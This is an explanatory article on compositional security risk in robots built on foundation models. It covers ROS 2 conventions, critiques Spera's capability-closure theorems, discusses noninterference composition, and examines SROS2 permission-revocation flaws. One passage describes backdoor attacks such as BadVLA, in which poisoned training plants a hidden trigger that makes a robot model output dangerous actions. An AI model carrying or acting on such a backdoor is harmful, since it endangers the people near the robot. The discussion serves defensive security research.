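# Compositional security risk in robots: how trustworthy components create new risks when integrated

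## What a robot stack is, and when a risk comes from the combination

A robot usually combines parts from many suppliers. One company makes the camera, another trains the model that interprets spoken instructions, a third writes the software that moves the arm, and a cloud provider may run part of the computation. Together these parts form the robot stack, the chain of hardware, software, models and services that turns sensor readings and instructions into motion. A component is any part of the stack that an engineer can check against its own specification, separately from the rest.

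Compositional security risk is the possibility that components that each meet their own specifications will, when combined, produce a robot that leaks private data, accepts unauthorized commands, or moves dangerously. Integration faults are familiar in every branch of engineering, but they matter more in robotics now that developers build robots around foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. These models may interpret instructions and scenes, plan tasks, or generate the robot's actions.

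### From "bring me the cup" to a moving arm

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security and privacy research on robots of this kind, divides the stack into seven modules. Suppose someone in a kitchen tells a robot, "bring me the cup".

The perception module turns the state of the kitchen at time $t$, written $s_t$, into an observation, $o_t = P(s_t)$, such as the label "cup" and a position in space. The planning module takes the instruction $u$ and all the observations so far and returns a plan, $p_t = G(u, o_{\le t})$, such as driving to the table, grasping the cup, and carrying it to the sofa. The plan makes sense only if the label is right, the position is in the coordinates that the planner's programmers expected, and the picture is recent. The planner's design also assumes that the speaker was entitled to give the instruction.

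The policy module then combines the plan and observations into an action, $a_t = \Pi(o_{\le t}, p_t)$, such as moving the gripper to a certain point and closing it. Its designers assume that this particular arm can carry out the plan and that an earlier module has checked whether the robot is allowed to. Kinematics control converts the action into commands for the individual joints, $c_t = K(a_t, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the robot's current state. It accounts for geometry and physical limits, so it will compute a smooth, feasible motion to any reachable target, whether that is a cup or a person's face. The execution module runs the motors, which brings the robot into a new state, $x_{t+1} = E(x_t, c_t)$. The movement also changes the camera's view, and the cycle starts again.

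The remaining two modules surround this loop. Middleware carries messages between the other modules and synchronises them. External supporting infrastructure covers everything outside the robot: communication links, cloud services, memory systems, software tools, remote monitoring and the supply chain. If the planner runs in a data centre, the robot sends a picture of the kitchen out of the house and receives a plan over the network. The robot's software can safely use that plan only if it came from the right service, unaltered and in time. The cloud service should process the picture only if the household agreed to share it.

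Foundation models fill different roles in the robot stack. A large language model, which works on text, or a vision-language model, which also takes images, typically does the planning. A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps images and instructions to actions, so it covers both planning and policy. Among the systems that Gong and colleagues list, PaLM-E plans and leaves the actions to a separate policy called RT-1, while OpenVLA does both. A VLA therefore removes the visible connection between planning and policy, but its output still has to reach a kinematics controller, which a separate team may have built.

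### What the middleware checks

Many developers use ROS 2, the redesigned successor to the open-source Robot Operating System (ROS), to carry messages between a robot's programs. Its basic unit is the node, a running program that should do one logical thing, according to ROS's *Nodes*. One node might run the camera and another the arm. A node publishes data on a named channel called a topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives the data. ROS's *Basic Concepts* calls the resulting network of nodes and connections the ROS graph.

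ROS 2 usually runs on top of the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industry messaging standard that several vendors implement. The ROS documentation on middleware vendors lists eProsima's Fast DDS as the default and Zenoh, a non-DDS protocol, as fully supported. Nodes using different vendors' DDS products can often communicate, but the ROS developers do not guarantee it. They advise using the same ROS version and middleware implementation throughout a system.

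Topics are anonymous by design. According to ROS's *Topics*, a subscriber generally receives data without identifying the publisher, though it can do so. This is convenient because a new camera driver can replace an old one without anyone changing the planner. But unless someone has added a check, the planner's code handles a message the same way whoever sent it.

ROS 2 also enforces the type of each message field, such as integer or string, but the field's meaning is defined only in documentation. For example, a motion sensor's message should give angular velocity in radians per second, but ROS has no automated way to ensure that it does.

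Open Robotics' *Standard Units of Measure and Coordinate Conventions* describes inconsistent units and coordinate conventions as a common source of integration issues. The document standardises on SI units and specifies the direction of each axis. On a robot's body, x is forward, y is left and z is up. Cameras often have a second frame in which x is right, y is down and z is forward. Suppose a cup is 60 centimetres in front of a camera, 10 to the right and 20 below. Its position in the camera's frame is (0.1, 0.2, 0.6). Software that reads those numbers in the body's frame will place the cup 10 centimetres ahead, 20 to the left and 60 up. The arm will then reach into empty space or towards a person standing there, even though every number has the correct type. Open Robotics also allows exceptions to the conventions if developers justify and document them, so two nodes can use different units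 even when the developers of both have followed the rules.

Motion commands depend on similar agreements. ROS's *JointTrajectoryPoint* stores the positions of an arm's joints as a plain list of numbers, in the same order as a separate list of joint names. The numbers are in radians for rotating joints and metres for sliding ones. If a program fills the list in a different order, the shoulder can receive the angle meant for the elbow.

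A receiver also has to trust the timing of its data. A hand moving at one metre per second is 30 centimetres away from where a picture 0.3 seconds old shows it. Under *Image*, ROS's definition of the camera message, the time stamp should record the moment of capture, and the message should name the camera's coordinate frame. If that name conflicts with the one in the accompanying calibration message, the behaviour is undefined. Velocity commands in Nav2, the navigation software for ROS 2, long carried no time stamp. *Twist Stamped for Velocity Commands in NAV2*, a post on the ROS community's forum, announced an optional stamped version, partly so that receivers could detect stale commands delayed by an overloaded connection. Nav2's developers later made the stamped version the default, but a stamp helps only if the receiving program reads it.

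### Security, privacy and safety

Gong and colleagues define security as preserving a robot's integrity, reliability and intended behaviour under attack or under conditions that cause failure. They define privacy as protecting sensitive information from excessive collection, inference, retention, exposure or misuse. They treat safety as the physical consequence of security and privacy failures, not as a separate category.

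In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in physically embodied AI, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the traditional distinction between safety and security by cause. Safety deals with random faults and unintended interactions, while security deals with deliberate attacks. They add that this distinction often does not hold in robots. For example, a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, may register a false obstacle because of an attacker's laser or a chance reflection, and the robot brakes or swerves in either case.

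The broader definition of security is more useful for compositional risk. Under the narrow definition, an accidental mismatch in units between components would be purely a safety matter, even though an attacker who discovers it can exploit it like any other weakness. But the broad definition also includes ordinary engineering mistakes that many security specialists would leave to their colleagues. A threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to be able to see and do, helps separate security problems from ordinary mistakes in a given case.

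### A test in three parts

A failure is compositional if it satisfies three conditions:

1. Each component involved meets its own specification.
2. The assembled robot breaches a security or privacy requirement.
3. The breach disappears when the components are separate.

The third condition excludes risks that come from a single component. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner's mapping program sends floor plans to the manufacturer, as its specification allows, but the owner requires that no floor plan leave the house. The first two conditions hold. The third fails because the program would send the plans whatever else was on the robot, so the problem is in that one component and its badly chosen specification.

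A verdict under this test always holds relative to a particular set of specifications, because the first condition depends on what they say. If the camera driver's specification had required positions in the robot's body frame, the driver in the earlier example would be defective, and the risk would not count as compositional. It therefore seems logically right to describe every compositional risk as a missing line in a specification. That description does not help much in practice, because the supplier of a camera driver cannot list the expectations of every planner that a customer may attach to it, and often only the person who connects the two can see which line is missing.

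### Propagation is a different problem

Compositional risk is easy to confuse with propagation, in which harm spreads from one faulty or compromised component through sound ones. Most chains of harm that the two surveys describe are cases of propagation.

A poisoned model is the standard example. Gong and colleagues describe BadVLA, an attack in which someone who controls the training of a VLA trains its perception component to react to a hidden trigger and trains the rest on clean data to preserve normal performance. Feng and colleagues trace a similar chain of events that begins earlier, when a poisoned demonstration in the training data leaves a backdoor in the model's parameters. In the kitchen, a robot with such a model might fetch cups faultlessly for months until someone puts the trigger object on the table. The model then outputs a dangerous action, and the kinematics controller,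 working correctly, converts that action into feasible joint commands.

This case fails the first condition. The poisoned model may well have passed its acceptance tests, because nobody showed it the trigger, but it still did not meet its specification, which presumably did not permit hidden triggers. The case also fails the third condition, because an engineer who showed the model the trigger on a workbench, with no robot attached, would see it output the wrong action.

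Combining two components that each work as documented can also create a risk, without a poisoned model. A planning program sends a gripper a force limit of 20. The program's documentation gives the unit as newtons, but the gripper's driver, from another maker, is documented as taking limits in pounds-force. The gripper may now squeeze a cup or a finger with up to 89 newtons. Neither program has a defect, and each works properly with components that use its units.

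Components can also make mismatched assumptions about permissions, which are more obviously useful to an attacker. For example, a cloud service might be specified to confirm the identity of whoever is speaking, and a planner to act only on requests from confirmed speakers. A visitor, correctly identified as a visitor, tells the robot to unlock the back door, and it does. The service's designers left it to the robot to decide what each speaker was allowed to do, but the planner's designers assumed that any confirmed speaker was authorized. The breach would not occur if the planner were connected to a service that confirms only members of the household.

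The remedies differ as well. Gong and colleagues point out that a monitor on the policy module may block a poisoned model's unsafe motions but cannot remove the poison; for that, someone has to replace the model. In the gripper case there is nothing to replace. A fresh copy of either program would behave just as before, and the engineer has to change what passes between them. (A single incident can contain both problems, for instance when an attacker gets in through a disagreement about permissions and the harm then spreads through sound components.)

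Feng and colleagues come close to this distinction when they argue that the main risk is often a broken "semantic, temporal, or physical contract between modules" rather than a vulnerable module. Mismatched units break a semantic contract, stale pictures break a temporal one, and a plan that the arm cannot carry out breaks a physical one. The visitor at the back door does not fit neatly into any of these types, so it seems best to add authority as a fourth.

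### Why robots are more exposed than office software

When two office programs disagree about units or permissions, the results can be expensive, but somebody can often correct the error before anyone acts on it. A robot acts on the error at once, and the action changes what the robot senses next. Feng and colleagues observe that physical dynamics can amplify an error in perception, planning or control before anything corrects it.

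Robots also tolerate less delay. Feng and colleagues cite work in which small delays in perception, planning or control pushed robots off course without triggering their fail-safes. Encryption and authentication add delay, so a security measure can meet its specification and still make a controller miss its deadline.

A robot's physical actions may be irreversible, and Gong and colleagues note that exposed sensor data is also hard to take back. They list the parties to a typical deployment as model providers, robot manufacturers, platform operators, system integrators, cloud services and the organisation using the robot. Office software also has many suppliers, but their products seldom jointly control a moving machine.

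### A gap in 96 papers

Gong and colleagues began with 290 candidate papers, kept 118 after reading the full texts, and classified a final set of 96, last updated in June 2026. One limitation they found in this literature is that compositional risk is poorly understood. They write that the services supporting a robot may be individually trustworthy and yet introduce new security and privacy risks once someone integrates them into the robot's control pipeline. These risks are hard to detect and to attribute to a cause.

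That statement is carefully hedged and should not be treated as a stronger claim than its authors made. They give no worked example and no estimate of how often such failures occur. The statement also covers only supporting services such as cloud backends and communication links, although the coordinate and gripper examples suggest that the problem is not limited to those.

The survey's own classification gives some indirect support to the view that the field has mostly looked for bad components. Its scheme includes an integration stage, in which engineers assemble the modules and test them as a complete robot. But no entry is under integration in the tables of representative studies, which cover the model, the robot and its supporting services. Nearly all are under development or deployment, with a few under specification or maintenance. The tables record when a risk enters or a defence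 applies, so this does not prove that nobody has studied integration.

The classification may also contribute to the gap. Gong and colleagues assign each paper to the layer where the risk is primarily introduced. This works well for a poisoned model, where the risk has a single origin. But someone classifying a paper about a disagreement between a cloud service and a planner must assign it to one of those layers, even though the risk originates in neither alone.

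The survey identifies the gap but offers no method for closing it. It reports related weaknesses, including a lack of shared benchmarks and of technical evidence for assigning responsibility after an accident. None of its seven open problems covers how to find a risk that arises between sound components. It comes closest when it calls for a unified protection framework that would account for interactions across layers, but it does not explain how to build one.

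## A minimal proof that two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe together

Gong and colleagues warned about compositional risk but gave no example. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses a complete example with only three capabilities and one rule to prove that two sets of capabilities can each be safe but unsafe when combined. Spera intended the proof for software agents, which complete tasks by calling online tools, but it is easy to apply to a robot.

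### Capabilities, rules and closure

In Spera's model, a capability is a point representing something a system has or can do, such as recognising speech or reading a database. A rule has a set of inputs, $S$, and a set of outputs, $T$, and applies only when all its inputs are present. For example, a rule might have "camera" and "wheels" as inputs and "floor plan" as its output, so a robot can map a home only if it has both. Mathematicians call a collection of such points and rules a directed hypergraph. An ordinary graph cannot directly express that two things are needed together, because each of its arrows starts from a single point.

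The closure of a starting set $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, is the set of all capabilities reachable from $A$, including those in $A$ itself. We find it by starting with $A$, adding the outputs of every rule whose inputs are all present, and repeating until nothing new appears. Using a capability does not consume it in this model, so each round either adds a capability or ends the process.

Let $F$ be a set of forbidden capabilities. A set $A$ is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden ($\mathrm{cl}(A) \cap F = \emptyset$). Spera's Theorem 9.2 states that there are safe sets $A$ and $B$ whose union is unsafe.

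The proof uses three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, of which only $f$ is forbidden, and a single rule, $\{u_1, u_2\} \to \{f\}$. With $u_1$ alone, the rule lacks an input, so $\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}$, which is safe. Likewise, $\mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}$ is safe. With both, the rule applies, so $\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$, which is unsafe.

For a home robot, let $u_1$ be a stored floor plan, $u_2$ a network link to the outside, and $f$ disclosure of the plan. A robot with a plan and no link cannot disclose it, and a robot with a link and no plan has nothing to disclose. A robot with both can. Suppose the mapping program's specification allows it to share the plan with other programs on the robot, and the network program's specification allows it to upload whatever those programs publish. If the household requires that no floor plan leave the house, the case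 satisfies all three parts of the test for compositional risk. It differs from the earlier vacuum cleaner, whose mapping program sent the plans out by itself. (Cryptography has an even purer case, in which someone splits a secret into two shares that each look random.)

This is the smallest possible example, because a joint rule needs two inputs and a separate output, which makes three capabilities. The failure cannot occur if every rule has a single input, because any forbidden capability then traces back through the rules to one starting capability. That capability came from $A$ or $B$, so at least one of those sets was already unsafe.

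### An old result

Spera calls the fact underlying this theorem "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians have long known it from Horn clauses, which are if-then rules with several conditions and one conclusion. It also appears in Petri nets, a standard model of concurrent processes, and security specialists have for decades studied attackers who combine harmless-looking privileges. In a follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera restated the theorem as one rule in Datalog, a database query language: $p_1 \wedge p_2 \Rightarrow q$.

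Similar rules are already used in practice. Khakpour and Skandylas (2024), in *Compositional Security Analysis of Dynamic Component-based Systems*, analysed attack graphs, in which an attacker achieves a result once all of a rule's preconditions hold. In their example, adding a file server to a document store removes one route of attack and opens another. But the file server has its own vulnerability, so the new attack does not meet the first condition for compositional risk.

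Spera considers the contribution to be what the result means for people who build and approve modular systems. An inspector who only computes the closure of each component separately will pass both halves of the floor-plan robot, however careful the inspector is. This is correct, and it matters wherever people approve parts individually, as with installable robot skills.

Some of the stronger statements go too far. A mapping program that releases only encrypted plans and keeps the key would repair the failure, since the network program would have nothing readable to upload, although Spera writes that better component design cannot repair it. In the model, this would count as a different capability to which the rule does not apply. Joint rules do not always cause the problem either, although the follow-up states that any system with them will have it. A robot that needs both water and beans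 to make coffee has a joint rule, but it is safe unless coffee is forbidden or leads to something that is.

For robots, the larger difficulty is that someone must first write the rule down. The floor-plan rule is obvious, but in the gripper example, an engineer who can write "this planner plus this driver leads to excessive force" has already found the fault.

The model also has no natural place for safeguards. Every subset of a safe set is safe in the model, so removing a capability can never create a danger. But a real robot may be safe only because a monitor blocks uploads of the floor plan or an emergency stop cuts power to the arm. An analyst could work around this by defining "unmonitored uploading" as a capability, but would have to define a similar capability for every safeguard.

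### Running the algorithm on a small robot

Suppose a robot has a camera, wheels and a network link, and three rules apply:

1. Camera and wheels give a floor plan.
2. A floor plan and a network link give disclosure, which is forbidden.
3. A camera and an arm give grasping.

Spera's closure algorithm gives each rule a counter for its missing inputs. It processes the capabilities one at a time and lowers the counter of every rule that needs the current capability. When a rule's counter reaches zero, the algorithm adds that rule's outputs to the set of capabilities.

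| Capability processed | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| Camera | 1 | 2 | 1 | |
| Wheels | 0 | 2 | 1 | Floor plan |
| Network link | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Floor plan | 0 | 0 | 1 | Disclosure |
| Disclosure | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

The robot is unsafe. It cannot grasp anything, because rule 3 requires an arm, which the robot lacks. The algorithm processes each capability once and crosses off each input of each rule at most once, so its running time is proportional to $n + mk$, where $n$ is the number of capabilities, $m$ the number of rules, and $k$ the largest number of inputs to any rule. A computer can therefore quickly check a robot with thousands of capabilities.

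In this example, any two of the three starting capabilities are safe together. The camera and wheels produce a plan but have no way to send it, and the link combined with either of the others produces no plan. An integrator who tested every pair of components would find nothing wrong.

### Minimal unsafe sets

The set {camera, wheels, network link} is minimally unsafe, meaning it is unsafe but removing any one member makes it safe. The robot has two other such sets, {floor plan, network link} and {disclosure}. A complete list of minimal unsafe sets would be useful because a combination of components is unsafe exactly when it contains one of them.

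Spera's Theorem 9.4 states that deciding whether a given set $B$ is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for any of them.

But this problem has a fast algorithm. The algorithm computes $\mathrm{cl}(B)$ and checks that it contains something forbidden. Then, for each member of $B$, it checks that the closure of the other members contains nothing forbidden. This takes at most $|B| + 1$ closure computations, or four for the camera, wheels and link. The theorem therefore cannot hold unless P = coNP, which would mean that every problem in coNP has a fast algorithm.

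The error is in a premise of the proof. Spera starts from the problem of checking whether a set is a minimal transversal, meaning that it includes at least one member of every group in a collection and no member can be removed without missing a group. Spera assumes this problem is coNP-complete, but the same method of removing one member at a time solves it quickly. Spera repeats the claim in the follow-up.

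Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is the hard part, because there can be exponentially many. Suppose a building has $n$ rooms, each with a camera and a microphone, and either sensor can tell whether the room is empty. The forbidden capability is knowing that the whole building is empty. This takes $2n + 1$ rules: two for each room, and one that combines the results from all the rooms. Any choice of one sensor per room is a minimal unsafe set, so there are $2^n$ minimal unsafe sets of sensors.

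To cover the building without a redundant sensor, a robot system must use exactly one sensor in each room. Each of the $n$ rooms has two sensors to choose from, so there are $2^n$ minimal unsafe sets of sensors. With 20 rooms and 40 sensors, that is 1,048,576 sets. (Sets that include intermediate results, such as "room 3 is empty", add many more.) No algorithm can list them all quickly, because just writing them out takes time exponential in $n$.

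Spera recommends computing the list once in advance and checking each new combination against it. This seems unnecessary for a particular robot, because one closure computation on the combined set is enough to determine whether it is safe, and will be much faster whenever the list is long. The list would be more useful to a designer who is still choosing parts and wants to know which ones not to combine.

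### Two more claims that fail

Spera's Theorem 8.4 concerns the number of capabilities a system gains when someone adds a set $B$ to those it already has. It states that this gain is submodular, meaning that it shows diminishing returns. An addition never gains more when made to a larger set than when made to a smaller one.

The three-capability example shows that closure size is not submodular. The closures of $\{u_1\}$ and $\{u_2\}$ each have size 1, but the closure of $\{u_1, u_2\}$ has size 3. Adding $u_2$ to the empty set therefore gains one capability, while adding it to $\{u_1\}$ gains two. Submodularity would require $1 + 1 \geq 3 + 0$, which is false. Theorem 8.4 fails because of the same joint rule that makes Theorem 9.2 true.

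Spera uses the theorem to support a greedy method, which picks the addition with the largest immediate gain at each step. The method supposedly achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible total. But suppose that $u_1$ and $u_2$ unlock 100 further capabilities only when combined, while two other capabilities each unlock one on their own. With two picks, the greedy method takes the other two and gains 4 capabilities, including the two it picked. Picking $u_1$ and $u_2$ gains 102. An analyst who used this method to estimate how much an attacker could achieve with two additions to a robot would underestimate it by a factor of more than 25.

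Another problem affects what Spera calls the safe audit surface, a report on what a system could safely acquire. It lists the capabilities that joint rules already make reachable, a "near-miss frontier" of single additions that would safely complete a rule, and a ranking of the $k$ additions that would unlock the most. For a robot with only a camera and wheels, an arm is on the frontier because it completes the rule for grasping. A network link would also complete a rule, but the definition excludes it because the result, disclosure, is unsafe.

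The report is supposed to be complete, meaning that every safely acquirable capability either appears in it or is reachable from something that does. The proof depends on Lemma 10.1, that every safe addition is on the frontier. The lemma fails for a robot with a camera, to which someone could add a speaker or a lamp, if there are no rules. Both additions are safe, but the frontier is empty because there is no rule to complete. The proof does not cover the case where a closure grows simply because the new capability is now in it. If the ranking has room for only one addition, it will omit either the speaker or the lamp, so the report will be incomplete.

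Theorem 9.2 and the closure algorithm do not depend on these results, so neither error affects them. An integrator can use the algorithm without relying on the rest.

### How common are joint dependencies?

Spera also looked for joint rules in 900 trajectories from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench. A trajectory is a record of the steps in a task that involves several software tools. Of the 900, 42.6% contained at least one joint rule (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). An automatic procedure identified the joint rules in ToolBench. Two people independently labelled a tenth of the sample, and their agreement score was 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

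None of the trajectories came from robots. A planned replication would include AgentBench, which has a household environment, but Spera listed its results as pending. The source of the data is also somewhat unclear, because in the follow-up Spera attributes the 42.6% to a telecommunications deployment with 12 capabilities.

A joint dependency is usually harmless. In Spera's travel example, booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check. The figure therefore suggests that joint rules are common in software tasks, but it does not measure how often two safe components become unsafe together.

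### Secrecy that fails on connection

In Spera's model, a system either can or cannot disclose a secret. Real leaks are often subtler, because an outsider may infer a secret from the order or timing of harmless messages. Researchers studied this problem in the 1980s for computers that handled both secret and public information.

Their central idea was noninterference. UC Davis' *Lecture 12, April 24* (2026) defines it by comparing what the public users see in two runs, one with every command and one with the secret users' commands deleted. If the outputs are always identical, the secret users do not interfere with the public ones. In symbols, $\mathrm{out}_L(c) = \mathrm{out}_L(\mathrm{purge}_H(c))$ for every sequence of commands $c$, where $L$ stands for the public users and $\mathrm{purge}_H$ deletes the secret commands.

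Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy a plausible version of this property, designed for systems whose behaviour is partly unpredictable, but violate it when connected. He published this work in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). UC Davis teaches the failure with two example systems called "cat" and "dog".

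Cat receives secret messages from both sides and sends others to its right. At some point it sends a public stop signal to the right, then publishes a bit that shows whether the total number of secret messages it has received and sent is even or odd. Since cat may have sent any number of messages, the bit alone gives an observer no information about what came in. Dog exchanges secret messages with its left neighbour and publishes its own even-or-odd bit when the stop signal arrives. Dog is secure for the same reason.

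When dog is connected to cat's right side, every message between them counts once in each total, so the totals can differ only by the secret messages that reached cat from outside. If the two public bits differ, an observer knows that at least one such message arrived.

*On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) analyses composition in terms of "corrections", which helps explain the failure. When cat is alone, one extra outgoing message cancels the effect of a secret arrival on cat's bit. When dog is connected, that message also changes dog's total, and a reply that corrects dog's total makes cat's wrong again.

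Another example, from UC Davis, is closer to ordinary robot software because the leak occurs through a full message queue. Two public programs, Louie and Dewey, send messages to a secret program, Hughie. Each uses its own queue, which holds one message. Each sends two messages and then publishes a digit, 0 for Louie and 1 for Dewey, but neither can send its second message until Hughie has taken the first. Hughie reads a secret bit and takes a message from Louie if the bit is 0 or from Dewey if it is 1. Only the program whose queue Hughie has emptied can continue, so the published digit equals the secret bit. None of the three programs can leak anything on its own, because Louie and Dewey receive no inputs and Hughie produces no outputs.

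All the messages in this example flow towards Hughie, but the waiting creates a hidden flow in the opposite direction. This feedback matters because Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback. Robots have a lot of feedback, both in their control loops and in queues of this kind.

McCullough's solution was a stronger property called restrictiveness. It excludes systems like dog, because if a secret message arrives just before the stop signal, no later message can correct dog's bit. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990), McCullough described restrictiveness as composable, meaning that connecting restrictive systems always produces another restrictive system.

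Strong security properties can exclude harmless systems. UC Davis gives the example of a program that only copies public inputs to a secret output. It leaks nothing to the public, but it violates strong noninterference, another composable property, because it produces secret outputs without secret inputs. Practical tools often enforce weaker conditions. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that several of them, including Jif and SPARK Examiner, enforce a secrecy condition that can fail when two programs that satisfy it run side by side.

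### Contracts between components

For many other requirements, engineers can compose components safely using assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. When connecting two components, an engineer checks that the guarantees of each satisfy the assumptions of the other.

In the floor-plan case, the network program's contract might assume that the program receives no private data and guarantee that no private data leaves the house. The mapping program guarantees only that its plans are accurate. That does not satisfy the network program's assumption, so the check fails before anyone switches the robot on. The engineer could add a filter whose guarantee satisfies the assumption.

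Feedback requires more care, because each of two components might meet its guarantee only if the other already meets its own. When the requirement is that something bad never happens, engineers can avoid this circularity by showing that each component's guarantee holds for at least one step longer than its assumption has held. Then, if both components start correctly, neither can be the first to fail.

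*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) explains why the best-known theory of this kind, by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, does not cover secrecy properties such as noninterference. The theory's contracts describe which individual runs of a system are acceptable, but secrecy depends on which other runs were possible. If every combination of secret inputs and public outputs can occur, the outputs reveal nothing about the secrets. Removing every run except those in which each public output repeats the previous secret input leaves only runs that were acceptable before, but the outputs now reveal the secret inputs.

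A contract can forbid a robot to send any message that contains a floor plan. But the robot needs a composable secrecy property, such as restrictiveness, to ensure that nobody can infer from its messages whether the family is at home. Proving such a property for every component would take a lot of work, but Mantel shows that some components need little or no analysis. An untrusted program can safely handle secrets if it cannot directly cause anything that an outsider can observe. The components that need proof are those that both handle secrets and produce observable outputs. On the floor-plan robot, that is the network program.

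## Secure ROS 2, where signed permissions and encryption failed at the connections

Secure ROS 2 (SROS2) is the set of features and tools that adds authentication, encryption and access control to ROS 2. It is real robot software, and a harder case than the floor-plan robot, whose one joint rule an engineer can find by eye. In 2022, researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore showed that a robot could keep using permissions the system's owner had withdrawn, without breaking any of the cryptography.

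### How a policy becomes a signed file

SROS2 relies on DDS to enforce its rules. The DDS security standard defines five plugins, of which ROS 2 uses three: authentication, access control and cryptography. *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019) explains that ROS 2 leaves out the logging and data-tagging plugins because the standard makes both optional and some DDS products lack them.

Suppose the owner of a fleet of cleaning robots wants one robot to operate only the doors in zone 1. The owner first creates a certificate authority, which is a pair of keys whose signatures every robot in the fleet trusts. The owner then gives the robot a private key and a certificate that ties the matching public key to a name. The owner writes a policy in ROS terms, such as "may publish on the zone 1 door topic", and an SROS2 tool converts it into a permissions file that DDS can read. A second file,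 the governance file, sets rules for the whole network, such as whether to admit programs without certificates and which parts of a message to encrypt. The certificate authority signs both files. Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022), in *SROS2*, call a group of programs that share one set of these files an "enclave".

When a program starts on the robot, SROS2 loads the files from a local directory, checks the signatures, and passes the contents to DDS. DDS then creates a participant, the unit that joins the network on behalf of one or more ROS nodes. Participants prove their identities to each other using their private keys, agree on a shared key, and encrypt their messages. DDS blocks the program from publishing on any topic that its permissions file does not allow.

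The signature check rejects even trivial edits. In an exercise in ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore*, adding a space or a blank line to a permissions file prevents the node from starting. A robot's user therefore cannot add more doors just by editing the file.

According to ROS 2's documentation, its security features are off by default. Even after the owner switches them on, a badly configured program will start without security unless the owner also selects strict enforcement.

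### One policy in three places

*On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the same policy now exists in three places, and all three copies have to agree.

| Place | What it contains | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's system | The permissions the owner currently grants | When the owner issues a new signed file |
| SROS2 on the robot | The signed file in the directory the robot has chosen | When the robot loads another file |
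| DDS participant | The permissions that DDS enforces | When the participant starts |

The three copies match when the owner first sets up the fleet, but permissions change often once the robots are working. When the cleaning robot finishes zone 1, the control station sends it to zone 2 and withdraws its access to the zone 1 doors. The new policy then has to reach all three places.

Deng and colleagues assumed that the owner had configured everything correctly, that the certificate authority was trustworthy, and that DDS encrypted the traffic. They also assumed that an attacker fully controlled one robot in the fleet, perhaps through a software bug, a malicious package, or a dishonest company that had contributed the robot. The attacker had the robot's valid credentials, could read and change its files, and could listen to nearby wireless traffic, but could not forge certificates or break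 the encryption.

This assumption about the attacker is reasonable because access control exists largely to limit robots that have valid credentials but can't be trusted. If the owner could trust every robot with valid credentials, authentication and encryption would provide most of the security needed.

### From 500,000 lines of code to a model

ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of Python, C++ and C code, far too many to check exhaustively, so Deng and colleagues built a small model of the parts that handle communication between nodes. They first represented the relevant code as a graph of 1,283 elements, which combined the code's syntax, order of execution, and the dependencies between its parts. They removed functions that only validate inputs or handle errors, which left 89, and then identified 23 key functions by hand.

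The resulting model has three kinds of process: an owner who issues and changes permissions, ROS nodes, and DDS participants. The researchers ran it through a model checker, a program that explores the states a model can reach. If a state violates a requirement, the checker outputs a counterexample, which is the sequence of steps that led to that state. The researchers used SROS2's sample project, which has two nodes and two topics.

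They derived six requirements from the *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* by Moulard, Hortala and colleagues (2019), an official draft that warns readers it is not exhaustive:

1. Every node may publish or subscribe to at least one topic.
2. Every topic has at least one permitted publisher and one permitted subscriber.
3. A participant's publishing permissions always match those the owner has set.
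4. The same holds for its subscription permissions.
5. A participant publishes or subscribes only if its own copy of the permissions allows it and the message channel is ready.
6. A permitted subscriber receives messages from permitted publishers but learns nothing else about those publishers.

The third requirement, as a formula, is

$$\square \bigwedge_{i,j} \left(\mathrm{pub}_{ij} = \mathrm{ppub}_{ij}\right).$$

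Here $\mathrm{pub}_{ij}$ is 1 if the owner allows node $i$ to publish on topic $j$ and 0 otherwise, $\mathrm{ppub}_{ij}$ is the corresponding permission in the DDS participant, and $\square$ means "always". If the owner withdraws the cleaning robot's access to a door topic but its participant keeps the old permission, then $\mathrm{pub}_{ij} = 0$ and $\mathrm{ppub}_{ij} = 1$, which is a violation.

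Taken literally, the formula is too strict, because even an honest robot would violate it briefly between the owner's decision and the update. But the two synchronisation failures below also violate a more reasonable requirement, that a participant must eventually lose any permission the owner has permanently withdrawn, because a malicious robot can keep the old permission indefinitely.

None of the four vulnerabilities the researchers found violates the fifth requirement. In the two synchronisation failures, DDS correctly enforces its own copy of the policy, but that copy is out of date.

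### Four vulnerabilities

The first vulnerability lies between the owner's policy and the robot's copy of it. When the owner issues a new permissions file, SROS2 replaces the old file but does not revoke it. The old file's signature is still valid, so a robot that has kept the file can present it again and pass the check, which does not test whether the permissions are current.

This fits the three-part test well. The owner's tool issues the correct new file, SROS2 accepts only files with a valid signature, and DDS enforces the permissions it receives. Together, they let a robot use a topic that the owner has closed to it. The breach disappears if the same signature check and DDS software operate with a policy that never changes, and the owner's tool on its own gives nobody access to anything. (The malicious robot does not meet its specification, of course, but it is the attacker in the threat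 model and the test applies to the components that should have stopped it.)

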